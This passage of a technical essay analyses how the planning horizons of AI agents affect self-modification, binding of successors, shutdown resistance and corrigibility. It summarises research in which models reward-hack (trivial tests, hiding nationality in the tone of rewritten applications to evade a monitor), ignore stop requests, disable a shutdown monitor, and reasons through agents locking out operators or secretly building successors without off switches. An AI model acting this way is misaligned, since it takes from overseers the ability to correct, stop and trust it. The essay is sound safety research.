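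The test also assumes that the agent evaluates the offers by everything it cares about, which an ordinary model predictive controller would not do. If the controller scored the offers with its own three-step plans and no terminal value, it would expect to carry out its present plan with or without the lock, and it would expect no gain from a longer look-ahead. It would therefore give up nothing for either, just like the naive receding-horizon agent. Its planning limit would act as its preference, even if its makers cared about all nine steps and wanted a successor that looked further ahead.

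### When a short-sighted agent can rewrite itself

Engineers may therefore give an agent a short horizon for convenience, and the agent may then treat that horizon as part of its goal. Everitt and colleagues showed that self-modification does not harm a perfectly rational agent. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax the assumption of perfect rationality in several ways and examine what happens when such agents can modify themselves.

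One of their agents discounts exponentially and chooses slightly worse than optimally, losing at most a small amount *ε* by its own discounted values. But a loss in the distant future hardly counts today, so the agent can stay within this limit and still change itself into something that later performs very badly.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts by 10% per step, so the most it can expect is a discounted total of 10. If *ε* is 0.01, the agent can act perfectly for 66 steps and then become an agent that collects nothing from then on. Measured from the first step, this loses slightly less than 0.01. A more short-sighted agent's performance can collapse sooner. If the agent discounts by half at each step, it needs to act well for only 8 steps.

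Tětek and colleagues point out that this matters little to someone who really discounts the future at the agent's rate, but a great deal to developers who care about the long term and introduced discounting only because the long term was too hard to optimise. They stress that these are worst cases, which assume the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and that not every such agent would do so badly. They leave open whether an agent that knew about its own imperfection would be more reluctant to change itself.

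They also consider an agent that optimises perfectly but discounts too steeply. Its worst possible loss is the same with or without self-modification and doesn't grow over time. Its later selves share its wrong discount factor, so it has no reason to modify itself.

The loss can still be very large. Suppose the correct discount is 1% per step and the agent uses 10%. In the worst case, it must choose between a reward of 1 at each of the first six or seven steps and a reward of 1 at every step after those. At 10%, the two options are about equally good, so the agent may take the early rewards. At 1%, that choice loses about 87, where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 100. Self-modification doesn't increase this loss, but it doesn't correct the short-sightedness.

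A moving window is not stable in this way. Suppose developers who care about nine steps give the saver a true three-step window to reduce computation. If the saver cannot modify itself, its spending is worth 18.3 units to the developers. If it can, and it foresees that its later selves will change its plan, it gives itself a deadline at step 3 and spends everything by then, which is worth nothing to the developers. If they also gave it the correct terminal value, it would spend 3 units at every step, and none of its selves would want to change the plan.

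## Which kind of horizon do AI training methods produce?

Developers rarely specify an agent's weights explicitly. In reinforcement learning, the weights follow from how the training program adds up rewards, and a small change to the program can turn one kind of horizon into another.

### Episodes that end

Training usually consists of many episodes, and developers often stop each one after a fixed number of steps. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) give two possible reasons for this in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The task itself may have a time limit, or it could go on forever and developers restart it only to give the agent more varied experience.

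If the task has a limit of *T* steps, the program gives each reward up to step *T* a weight of 1 and each later reward a weight of 0, so training reinforces what a fixed-deadline agent would do.

The agent can learn to do this only if it knows how much time is left. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap for a reward of 1. The trap has no exit and costs the agent 1 at every later step, so the best plan is to jump at the last step. An agent that sees the remaining time can learn this. An agent that does not see it must treat every step alike, and if the episode has three or more steps, it does best never to jump. (With two steps, it could gain 0.25 on average by jumping with a probability of one half at each step.)

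Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as it could in 300 steps. When the robot could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued, but falling after step 300 did not count against it. A naive receding-horizon robot would always plan such a dive for the end of its window and keep putting it off.

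### When the agent cannot see the limit

Pardo and colleagues tested 19 standard robot-control tasks in which the agent isn't shown the remaining time by default. Showing the agent the remaining time improved results on several of them. An agent that remembered when it started could also work out the remaining time by counting steps, if the limit never changed.

An agent without this information learns as if each step had a random chance of ending the episode. In another example, an agent moves around a grid for at most three steps. It gets a reward of -1 for each move and 50 or 20 for reaching one of two goals. Starting positions are random, so from a typical square the episode continues after the next move in two cases out of three. The agent therefore learns to multiply the value of the next square by 2/3, on top of an ordinary discount of 1% per step.

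These weights shrink by about a third per step, which is exponential discounting. The agent's later selves agree with one another, but they all misjudge the task. The agent values a square next to the larger goal at 49 and, by the same rule, a square four moves away at about 12, although it cannot reach the goal from there in three steps. It therefore walks towards goals it has no time to reach, while an agent that sees the time stays put and avoids the penalty for moving.

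The apparent chance of ending also depends on what the agent does. Pardo and colleagues note that the chance of ending at the starting position would appear to be 1/*T* per step if the agent stayed there for the whole episode, and zero if it always left immediately. So the agent's effective discount can change during training even if nobody changes the program.

### Exponential discounting without an end

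If the task has no natural end, developers can keep the short episodes and change how the program treats the last step. Reinforcement learning often uses a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each situation. When a time limit interrupts an episode, the program can add the estimated value of the last situation instead of counting later rewards as zero. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

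A reward *n* steps away then has weight *γ*ⁿ, where *γ* is the discount factor, and there is no last step. With *γ* = 0.99, the weight halves about every 69 steps. Because the discounting is exponential, the agent's preferences between future rewards don't change as time passes.

In the grid example, this agent always heads for the goal worth 50, even if getting there takes more than three steps. The hopping robot, trained this way on 200-step episodes, learned to hop for at least a million steps. The length of the training episodes therefore does not determine the agent's horizon. Episodes of 200 steps can produce either an agent that dives at the end or one that keeps going, depending on how the training program treats the time after step 200.

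### Valuing the next *H* steps

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to predict its rewards over a fixed number of future steps. The agent learns a separate value function for each horizon from 1 to *H*. It learns the one-step value from the immediate reward, and the two-step value from the immediate reward plus the one-step value of the next situation. It learns the value for each longer horizon in the same way, using the value for the horizon one step shorter.

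This is meant to keep training stable. An ordinary value function is trained partly on its own estimates, so its errors can compound without limit. Here each value function uses estimates only from the one below it, and the lowest, which covers zero steps, is exactly 0.

At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest value over the next *H* steps. Its weight on a reward *n* steps away is therefore *γ*ⁿ if *n* < *H*, and 0 otherwise. With *γ* = 1, these are the weights of a receding-horizon agent.

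The agent is also a naive planner. Its value for *H* steps is calculated as if, at the next step, it will choose the best action for the remaining *H* − 1 steps. But at that step it again chooses the best action for *H* steps. With *γ* = 1 and *H* = 2, it would wait forever for the growing prize.

A fixed-deadline agent could use the same value functions, starting with the one for *H* steps, then the one for *H* − 1 steps, and so on down to one. A sophisticated planner would instead need estimates that predict the next *H* − 1 steps from what the agent will actually do. De Asis and colleagues compute such predictions for a given way of behaving, but their agents do not use them to choose actions.

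Short windows sometimes worked better than long ones. De Asis and colleagues tested windows of 8, 16, 32 and 48 steps in a maze where a random move replaced the agent's choice 75% of the time. The agent lost 1 point per step until it got out, which took the best possible agent 61.77 steps on average. A window of 8 performed badly, but 16 did considerably better than the longer ones, probably because the distant future was too random to predict well from limited experience. They wanted the agent to leave the maze quickly, not just to do well over the next 16 steps, so its window was a planning limit built into its weights.

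A window does little harm to an agent that also discounts, as long as the window is long enough. But with *γ* = 0.99, a 64-step window leaves out over half of the agent's total discount weight.

### Discount factors that change

A changing discount factor can cause conflict between an agent's selves, but not if it depends only on the date. For example, if the factor is 0.5 between steps 3 and 4 and 1 between all other steps, every self before step 4 gives step 4 half the weight of step 3, so they all agree. A factor that depends on what happens in the environment, as in earlier work that De Asis and colleagues cite, also causes no conflict if every self applies the same rule.

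If the factor depends on the delay from the present, the selves generally disagree, as they do with hyperbolic discounting or a moving window.

Developers can also change the discount factor during training. Suppose they raise it from 0.99 to 0.999, so that a reward's weight halves with about every 693 steps of delay instead of every 69. Before the change, the agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 2 in 100 steps, which is worth 0.73 to it. After the change, the later reward is worth 1.81, so the agent waits. Each version discounts exponentially, so its own preferences stay consistent over time, but the two versions rank these rewards differently.

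*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) treats the discount factor as part of an agent's goal. In Hudson's model, an optimal agent takes into account that it will pursue a new goal if someone changes its current one. Judged by the old discount factor, the successor with a discount factor of 0.999 would give up too much early reward. An agent that foresaw the change would therefore have a reason to care whether the developers made it.

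The table shows the weight that an agent gives to a reward *n* steps away.

| Training set-up | Weight on a reward *n* steps away | Do later selves agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit the agent can see | 1 up to the limit, then 0 | Yes |
| Time limit the agent cannot see | Roughly (1 − 1/*T*)ⁿ, depending on behaviour | Yes, but they misjudge the task |
| Exponential discounting without an end | *γ*ⁿ | Yes |
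| Next *H* steps, valued afresh at each step | *γ*ⁿ if *n* < *H*, otherwise 0 | No, if *H* is 2 or more |
| Discount factor that depends on the date | Product of the factors up to that date | Yes |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1/(1 + *n*) | No |
| Developers raise *γ* from 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.99ⁿ before, 0.999ⁿ after | Not across the change |
| Present step only | 1 if *n* = 0, otherwise 0 | They may differ, but nothing is at stake |

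### One step for the agent, many for the overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately train agents on the present step only. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early action setting up a later one. Ordinary training adds up the rewards of the whole episode, so the early action gets credit for the later reward. The agent's earlier and later selves then cooperate on the hack, as those of a fixed-deadline agent would, against the designers' intentions.

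With MONA, each action earns only the reward for that step, which combines the ordinary reward from the environment with an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer, a person or another AI system, must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. As explained earlier, a self with a window of one step will not give up any reward to influence its successors, so it has no reason to prepare a hack for them.

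The one-step agent can still act with foresight, over the overseer's horizon, because its reward includes the overseer's estimate of future value. Suppose the saver with 27 units is rewarded at each step with the logarithm of what it spends, plus the overseer's estimate of what the remaining units are worth. If the overseer counts rewards up to step 3, the agent spends 9, 9 and 9. If the overseer counts rewards up to step 9, the agent spends 3 at each step. If the overseer always counts three steps, including the current one, the agent spends 9, 6 and 4 in the first three steps.

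Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's estimates equal the value of the best way to continue, the one-step agent performs as well on the whole task as any agent could. They also prove that if the estimates equal the value of continuing as some expert would, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

The overseer's horizon would also determine which successor the agent builds. The agent gains nothing from what a successor does later, so it will build whichever one the overseer rates most highly at the time. But it has a reason to mislead the overseer about the successor's merits, because it can still gain by manipulating the approval for its present action, as Farquhar and colleagues show.

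### What the MONA experiments found

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

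In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them based on the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

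The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, while the one trained with MONA came close to 0.4. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality gave both models penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. The ordinary model had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and then used the tone of the text to decide.

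Further tests suggest how this cooperation developed. Farquhar and colleagues gave the rewritten texts to an untrained copy of the model and compared its decisions with the trained model's. Early in training, the copy did about as well as the trained model, so the hack relied on the tone that any such model would pick up. Later, the trained model did better, which means its two steps had come to depend on each other.

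In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. The experimenters varied the agent's horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking.

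The longer horizons in this experiment resemble receding-horizon control, with the overseer's estimate as the terminal value. If the estimate is exact, the selves agree because they all maximise the same total. If it is zero, each self maximises only the rewards inside its own moving window. Farquhar and colleagues warn that rewards outside the window still have some influence, because they affect what the agent does at later steps within the window. In one of their examples, an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, while an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91.

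MONA stops working if the overseer bases approval on outcomes, because the reward then brings back the longer horizon. When the experimenters let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the rewritten text, the model learned to encode nationality again.

These experiments are small, and two of them have only two steps. In the first, the designers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it had room to improve, and they built all three to make hacking possible. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and it cannot teach an agent a brilliant plan that its overseer does not recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for 2025 systems.

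Hudson proposes another one-step goal, in which the foresight comes from the AI's own predictions. The reward for an action is the AI's estimate of how well its original goal would be achieved after that action if it refused any change to the goal, plus a small bonus for accepting changes. If its predictions are right, the AI pursues the original goal over the original horizon, even though its own discount factor is 0.

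### What a trained system comes to want

The weights in the table describe what training rewards. A trained system might have a different goal, because many goals can produce the same behaviour during training.

Suppose one robot counts only the first 300 steps, and another counts every step but has learned that nothing happens after step 300. Both dive just before the end. If someone shows them that the world continues, the first robot still has no reason to prepare for later steps, but the second does. It might build a long-lasting successor, even though both robots received the same rewards.

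Conversely, training on one step does not prevent behaviour that works over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can still write coherent paragraphs.

An accident in the loan experiment showed how much a system's earlier tendencies can affect the results of training. The experimenters reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still avoided mentioning nationality and hid the information in its tone. The experimenters think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training.

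For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks. A model may still pursue such hacks because of the character its developers gave it, even though its training does not reward them. However, some evidence suggests that the incentive matters by itself. In the grid experiment, one agent started with a habit of blocking the camera, and training with MONA removed the habit.

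### Do language models keep their preferences?

An AI system might also change its goals when it thinks about them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) calls a property of a system "reflectively stable" if the system would keep it when given the choice to modify itself. By this definition, a fixed deadline is reflectively stable and a moving window is not, at least for a sophisticated planner.

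Lucassen and colleagues worried that a model might behave as intended only until it re-examined its highest-level aims, so they tested how readily models reconsider a plan and how stable their preferences are. In one test, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had to start solving a quadratic equation by factoring and switch to the standard formula if that failed. The researchers interrupted the model at intervals to ask whether it should switch, and compared its answers with when it actually switched. They also checked the two models' preferences for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

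They report that the reconsideration they feared was more common in larger and more capable models, which also had less stable preferences. The evidence is limited because the preference test compared only two models, both of which OpenAI has since replaced with far more capable ones. The test would also miss the instability of a moving window, in which an agent's preferences at different times conflict but its preferences at any one time contain no cycles.

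### How to test a model's choice of successor

Asking a language model the questions that economists ask people, such as the earlier choice between $100 and $110 a day later, would be a weak test for the same reversal. The model never receives the money and has no use for it, and its answers may only imitate what people have written about such choices. Two separate conversations are also not two selves of one agent, since neither inherits anything from the other.

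A test of successor choice would need to let the agent carry resources from one step to the next, and the result would have to depend on how the successor uses them. The savings example could serve as a game. At step 1, the agent has 27 units and can give up some of them to choose its successor. One candidate uses everything by step 3, one plans three steps ahead at every step, and one plans to the end of step 9.

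According to the earlier calculations, a sophisticated receding-horizon agent with a three-step window would give up as many as 9 units for the successor that finishes at step 3. An agent that cares about nine steps but plans only three ahead would give up as many as 8.7 for the successor that plans furthest ahead. An agent with a fixed deadline at step 3 would give up nothing.

The researcher would first need to try the game on agents whose horizons are known. A robot trained with a visible time limit could represent the fixed deadline. For the moving window, the researcher would have to build a version of De Asis and colleagues' agents that predicts its own later choices, because the originals are naive and would give up nothing for any successor.

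The experiment would need more precautions with a language model. If the researcher described one successor as shutting down after step 3, the model's choice might reflect what it has read about shutting down AI systems. It would be better to give the successors neutral names and let the model watch each one play. The researcher should also not train the model on the choice itself, since the model might then learn to pick whatever the training rewarded.

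Another check would be to repeat the game but let the model first choose a successor at step 2. A model with a deadline at step 3 should still choose one that finishes at step 3, while a model with a moving window of three steps should now choose one that finishes at step 4.

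## Which kind of horizon leaves an agent easier to shut down and correct?

An agent that would give up resources to choose its successor also has a reason to care whether anyone switches that successor off or changes its goals. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

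Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, narrows the question to situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. In those situations, the agent should stop when asked, and encouraging people to ask does no harm. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown that an agent like this is hard to build. Staying on helps with most goals, but an agent may also have the goal of respecting people's wishes, which could outweigh its other goals. The agents compared below care only about their own rewards, so the comparison covers the effect of the horizon on agents without that goal.

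### While the agent still has something to lose

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and its operators plan to switch it off at the end of the current step. The table shows how much reward it would give up to stay on.

| Present step | Fixed deadline (last counted step 10) | Receding horizon (*H* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
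| 15 | 0 | 9 |

At step 1 the two agents have the same reason to resist, but only the fixed-deadline agent's reason fades over time. Thornley proves more generally that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses early on to prevent or cause a later button press, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. A fixed-deadline agent becomes less patient as its date approaches.

The fixed-deadline agent's reluctance to be shut down fades only if the reward arrives steadily. If the whole reward of 10 arrives when the agent finishes the task at step 10, the agent would lose all of it whether it was shut down at the end of step 1 or step 9.

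Current AI models sometimes give a similar reason for carrying on. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop at ten points in recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check that each request came from the operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers. In the software repairs, the rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, and in 14.4% of the non-compliant responses the model's stated reason was that the work was nearly finished. But in the command-line tasks the rate peaked in the middle of the session.

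One request told the model to stop because it had used 95% of its token budget. In response, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An approaching limit can therefore make a system hurry instead of stopping. The experiment can't show what horizon these models have, because training that rewards finished tasks could produce the same behaviour in a model with any horizon.

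Operators can also announce a shutdown in advance, for example by saying at step 1 that they will switch the agent off at the end of step 14. The fixed-deadline agent in the table never stands to lose anything. The receding-horizon agent has nothing to lose at steps 1 to 5, because its window ends at step 14 or earlier. It stands to lose one reward at step 6, and nine by step 14.

The receding-horizon agent would therefore let operators install a shutdown timer at step 1, and would help them for a small reward. From step 6, it would have a reason to remove the timer, so operators who want to use its early indifference must install one that its later selves cannot remove.

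### A lock that shuts out the operators

Changing an agent's goals is also difficult because a receding-horizon agent may already have changed them. For example, if the saver has 27 units and *H* = 3, self 1 might rewrite self 2's weights so that it spends 9 at step 2 and 9 at step 3. If the operators then restore the original program from a backup before step 2, the moving window returns and self 2 spends 6.

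Self 1 values the rewritten successor at 27 units and the original at 18. If it thinks the operators have an even chance of restoring the original, it would give up almost 5 units to stop them. A fixed-deadline saver would give up nothing, since its original program already suits it.

Operators correct an agent by changing what its later selves do, so a lock that holds those selves to a plan makes correction harder. Self 1 could give the operators a key. But if the lock is on the units and self 2 still has a moving window, self 2 will want the lock opened, and may ask the operators to open it or mislead them into opening it. A key therefore makes the lock less reliable, which gives self 1 a reason not to provide one, even if it has no conflict with the operators.

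A fixed-deadline agent doesn't need such a lock, but it still has a reason to resist some corrections. If the operators moved its deadline from step 3 to step 9, starting at step 2, its later selves would spend 2.25 units per step. The first self values that outcome at only 10.7 units in total, so it would give up as many as 16 of its 27 units to prevent the change. The receding-horizon saver, if it cannot bind its successors, would give up only about 11 units to prevent the same change, because it already expects them to save more than it would like.

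Everitt and colleagues found that an agent which judges the future by its present utility function will not harm its own goals. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from research of this kind that an agent may treat the people who set and enforce its goals as another part of the environment to shape. Fixed-deadline and receding-horizon agents both have a motive to do this, but only the receding-horizon agent also has a reason to interfere with its successors when nobody is trying to correct it.

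### When the agent has nothing left to lose

After its deadline, a fixed-deadline agent would give up nothing to avoid shutdown, unless it is uncertain about the time, as described earlier. An unbound receding-horizon agent never reaches this point, because each new self has a new window. A receding-horizon agent that has bound its successors does reach it, at the end of the window in which it bound them. Binding can therefore make an agent harder to correct at first but easier to shut down later.

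An agent that doesn't mind being off also has no reason to care about the state it leaves things in. Suppose that on the last step it counts, the agent can earn a little more reward by using the backup battery of its own shutdown system. The agent will use the battery, because the shutdown system needs it only after that step.

The carelessness can begin before the last step. Suppose dumping waste brings a small gain now and a large loss five steps later. A fixed-deadline agent whose last counted step is 10 does not dump waste at steps 1 to 5, but does at steps 6 to 10. A receding-horizon agent with *H* = 10 never dumps it, because the loss always falls inside its window. If the loss came ten steps later, the receding-horizon agent would dump waste at every step, and its later selves would suffer the losses.

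Fixed deadlines therefore suit tasks that end, where somebody else will look after whatever is left behind. The operators should take back control of resources and safety equipment while the agent has enough time left to care about the consequences of mistakes. Redeploying the agent with a new deadline each day brings back its reasons to avoid interruption and makes it careless in the final steps of every day.

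Moving windows suit work that never ends, such as running a power station. An agent with a long enough window has a reason at every step to maintain equipment that would otherwise fail soon. But an operator who chooses a moving window to avoid a careless final step may still get one, because an agent that becomes able to bind its successors will give them a deadline if they would otherwise act against its plan. The operator didn't choose that deadline and may not know about it.

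### Would the proposed safeguards stop the agent from binding?

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its programmers' attempts to correct it. They list four conditions. The agent must:

1. tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off
2. not manipulate or deceive its programmers
3. repair safety measures that break, or at least report the fault
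4. preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop it, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Arbital extends the last condition to an agent that moves part of its thinking outside itself.

The fourth condition would rule out binding a successor in a way the programmers can't undo. It would still allow self 1 to give self 2 a deadline at step 3, as long as the programmers could change it. The conditions also describe what an agent should do, but not how to make it do so. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would satisfy a similar list of conditions and did not find one.

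Their simplest attempt gives the agent its ordinary utility if nobody presses the button and a separate utility for shutting down if somebody does. If the shutdown utility is too low, the agent will give up other things it values to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will do the same to get them to press it. They suggest the agent may need to be indifferent between the two cases.

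A moving window makes this balance harder to strike. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step with *H* = 10, and the programmers may switch it off just before step 5. Self 5 would lose ten rewards, so an immediate compensating reward of 10 makes it indifferent to shutdown. Self 1 counts only six of the lost rewards, those from steps 5 to 10, but it counts all of the compensation. It would gain 4 from the shutdown, so it has a reason to cause one. Compensation of 6 would make self 1 indifferent, but self 5 would then resist.

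If the agent instead has a fixed deadline after step 10, both selves lose six rewards, and a payment of 6 compensates both exactly. For the receding-horizon agent, the payment must arrive at 1 per step, as the lost rewards would have, so that every self counts as much payment as loss. Even this wouldn't stop the agent from binding self 2, because the agent would be indifferent to the button but would still care how self 2 spends the savings. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the button working.

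#### Five values in order of priority

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate goals. In order of priority, it should wait for human approval, keep the off switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task well. The goals' weights are far enough apart that, for example, doing the task well can't make up for failing to wait for approval.

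Nayebi's agent adds up discounted rewards over a fixed number of rounds, so it has a fixed deadline and no reason to bind its later selves. If a developer gave the same five goals a moving window, the agent would gain from locking 18 units into a schedule of 9 and 9. Several of its goals would limit how it could do this:

- It would have to ask a human before setting the lock.
- It could say nothing false about the lock, though Nayebi notes that a truthful message can still leave out crucial information.
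- It would incur a penalty if the lock disabled the off switch. The penalty compares the switch's condition now with its predicted condition one step later, so a lock with a delayed effect might avoid the penalty when the agent sets it.
- Any agent it created would have to inherit the five goals word for word, so it could not create a successor with a different deadline.

These limits would prevent secret binding and binding by replacement, but they would still allow a lock that a human approved without understanding what it did.

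The guarantee also weakens as the number of rounds grows. Assuming the agent learns its goals with small errors, Nayebi bounds the chance that it ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The bound multiplies the errors by an amount that depends on the number of rounds and the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.5, the multiplier is 7 for three rounds and 1,023 for ten.

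An attacker might also alter the agent or one of its descendants. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever break the rules. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible. One check could cover every step a fixed-deadline agent cares about, though it would have to continue past the deadline to catch the agent's neglect afterward. Operators of a receding-horizon agent would have to keep repeating the check.

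#### Free refusal

Hudson's one-step goal, described earlier, rewards each action according to how well the original goal would do if the agent refused all corrections. Because the agent can actually refuse them without penalty, it has no reason to prevent them in other ways. In an extended version, the agent can also refuse corrections to any agent it creates, and it incurs a penalty larger than any possible gain if it creates one that lacks the same property.

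Hudson's goals use exponential discounting, so the agent's earlier and later selves agree. If a developer applied the method to a goal with a moving window, locking the units would be worth 27 and leaving them unlocked 18, so the agent would lock them. Free refusal wouldn't help, because the agent isn't trying to block a correction. The penalty wouldn't apply either, because a lock on some units is not a new agent.

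The lock could still keep the operators out. Hudson acknowledges that an AI may block its own shutdown as an unintended side effect. The experiments with language models tested deliberate interference, not a lock aimed at the agent's own later self. Three models worked on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time when the prompt told them that they could, and 1% of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed goal.

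#### Agents that don't compare lives of different lengths

Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent doesn't prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, so it has no reason to give anything up for a delay. It would also follow a second rule, rejecting an option if another is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for some.

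Under this rule, the receding-horizon saver should take a free lock. If the operators shut it down after step 1, it has spent 9 units with or without the lock. If they shut it down after step 2, it has spent 9 and 9 with the lock, and 9 and 6 without it. After step 3, it has spent 9, 9 and 9 with the lock, and 9, 6 and 4 without it. The lock is never worse, and it is better if shutdown comes after step 2 or later. If setting the lock uses up some units at step 1, the agent does worse with it when shutdown comes right after that step, so the rule allows the agent to bind itself but doesn't require it.

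A critic of the proposal raised a related problem on a forum. Imagine an AI that follows this rule and wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It could build a successor without a shutdown button, either openly or in secret. If it builds openly, people may shut it down, and they will find the successor easier to fight. The rule compares the two plans separately for each time of shutdown. Even if the AI survives long enough to finish, the secret successor makes more paperclips, so the rule doesn't exclude secrecy. Shutting down the original makes no difference once the successor exists.

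The reply was that if people let the AI build openly, they are probably more willing to cooperate than it had thought, which makes building openly look better. The critic answered that it is unclear why people would fail to stop the AI in such an unlikely case. A receding-horizon agent has another reason to build a successor, because it wants one with a different horizon from its own.

The proposal also makes agents less useful. In an example from Thorstad, an agent collecting coins in a small grid can press a button that extends the game from two steps to five. An agent trained to be neutral about length chooses each length half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. If the short game yielded 1 coin and the long one 100, the agent would average 50.5 coins, while always choosing the long game would yield 100.

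### Removing the motive or the means

Soares and colleagues object to penalising behaviour such as building agents without shutdown buttons. An agent that still has a motive for the behaviour will look for methods that the penalty's definition misses, and they think it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. The same argument favours using weights on which all the agent's selves agree, instead of penalising the agent for binding its later selves.

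A fixed end date keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time, but it makes the agent careless near the end and uninterested in work that continues past that date. Exponential discounting also keeps preferences consistent, without an end date. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns 1 per step would always give up as much as 9 to avoid an immediate shutdown, the same as the receding-horizon agent with *H* = 10. Unlike that agent, it would not later disagree with its earlier plans. However, its reluctance to shut down never fades, and it will also want to stop its operators from changing its discount factor.

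Rewarding an agent only for its current step, with an overseer's approval in place of future rewards, also removes its motive to resist shutdown or correction. The agent can then account for long-term consequences no better than the overseer does when giving approval.

Developers who need a moving window can give the agent little that it can store, so that it has less to lose from being shut down or corrected. But an agent with no stores can't prepare for emergencies or save for a large project.

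They could also adapt Hudson's method, which already bases the reward on something that won't happen. If the estimate were also based on later selves carrying out the present plan, the saver would value its units at 27 with or without a lock, so it would give up nothing to get one. It would then be a naive planner and would wait forever for the growing prize.

An agent still has a motive to bind after operators take away the means. Operators can deny the agent access to its own code, forbid it to create other agents and release its resources a little at a time. These restrictions also prevent it from using helpers and improvements that would have benefited the operators too. The saver would still give up a third of its units for a way around the restrictions.

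Operators could instead provide the lock and keep the ability to undo it. Suppose they offer to fix the saver's deadline at step 3, and self 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that they will later restore the moving window. Self 1 values this offer at about 25.9 units, compared with 27 for a perfect lock of its own and 18 for no lock. It would therefore accept the offer if making its own lock would use up more than about 1.1 units. This works only while the operators seldom undo the lock, and they must decide before step 3 who will look after whatever the agent leaves behind.
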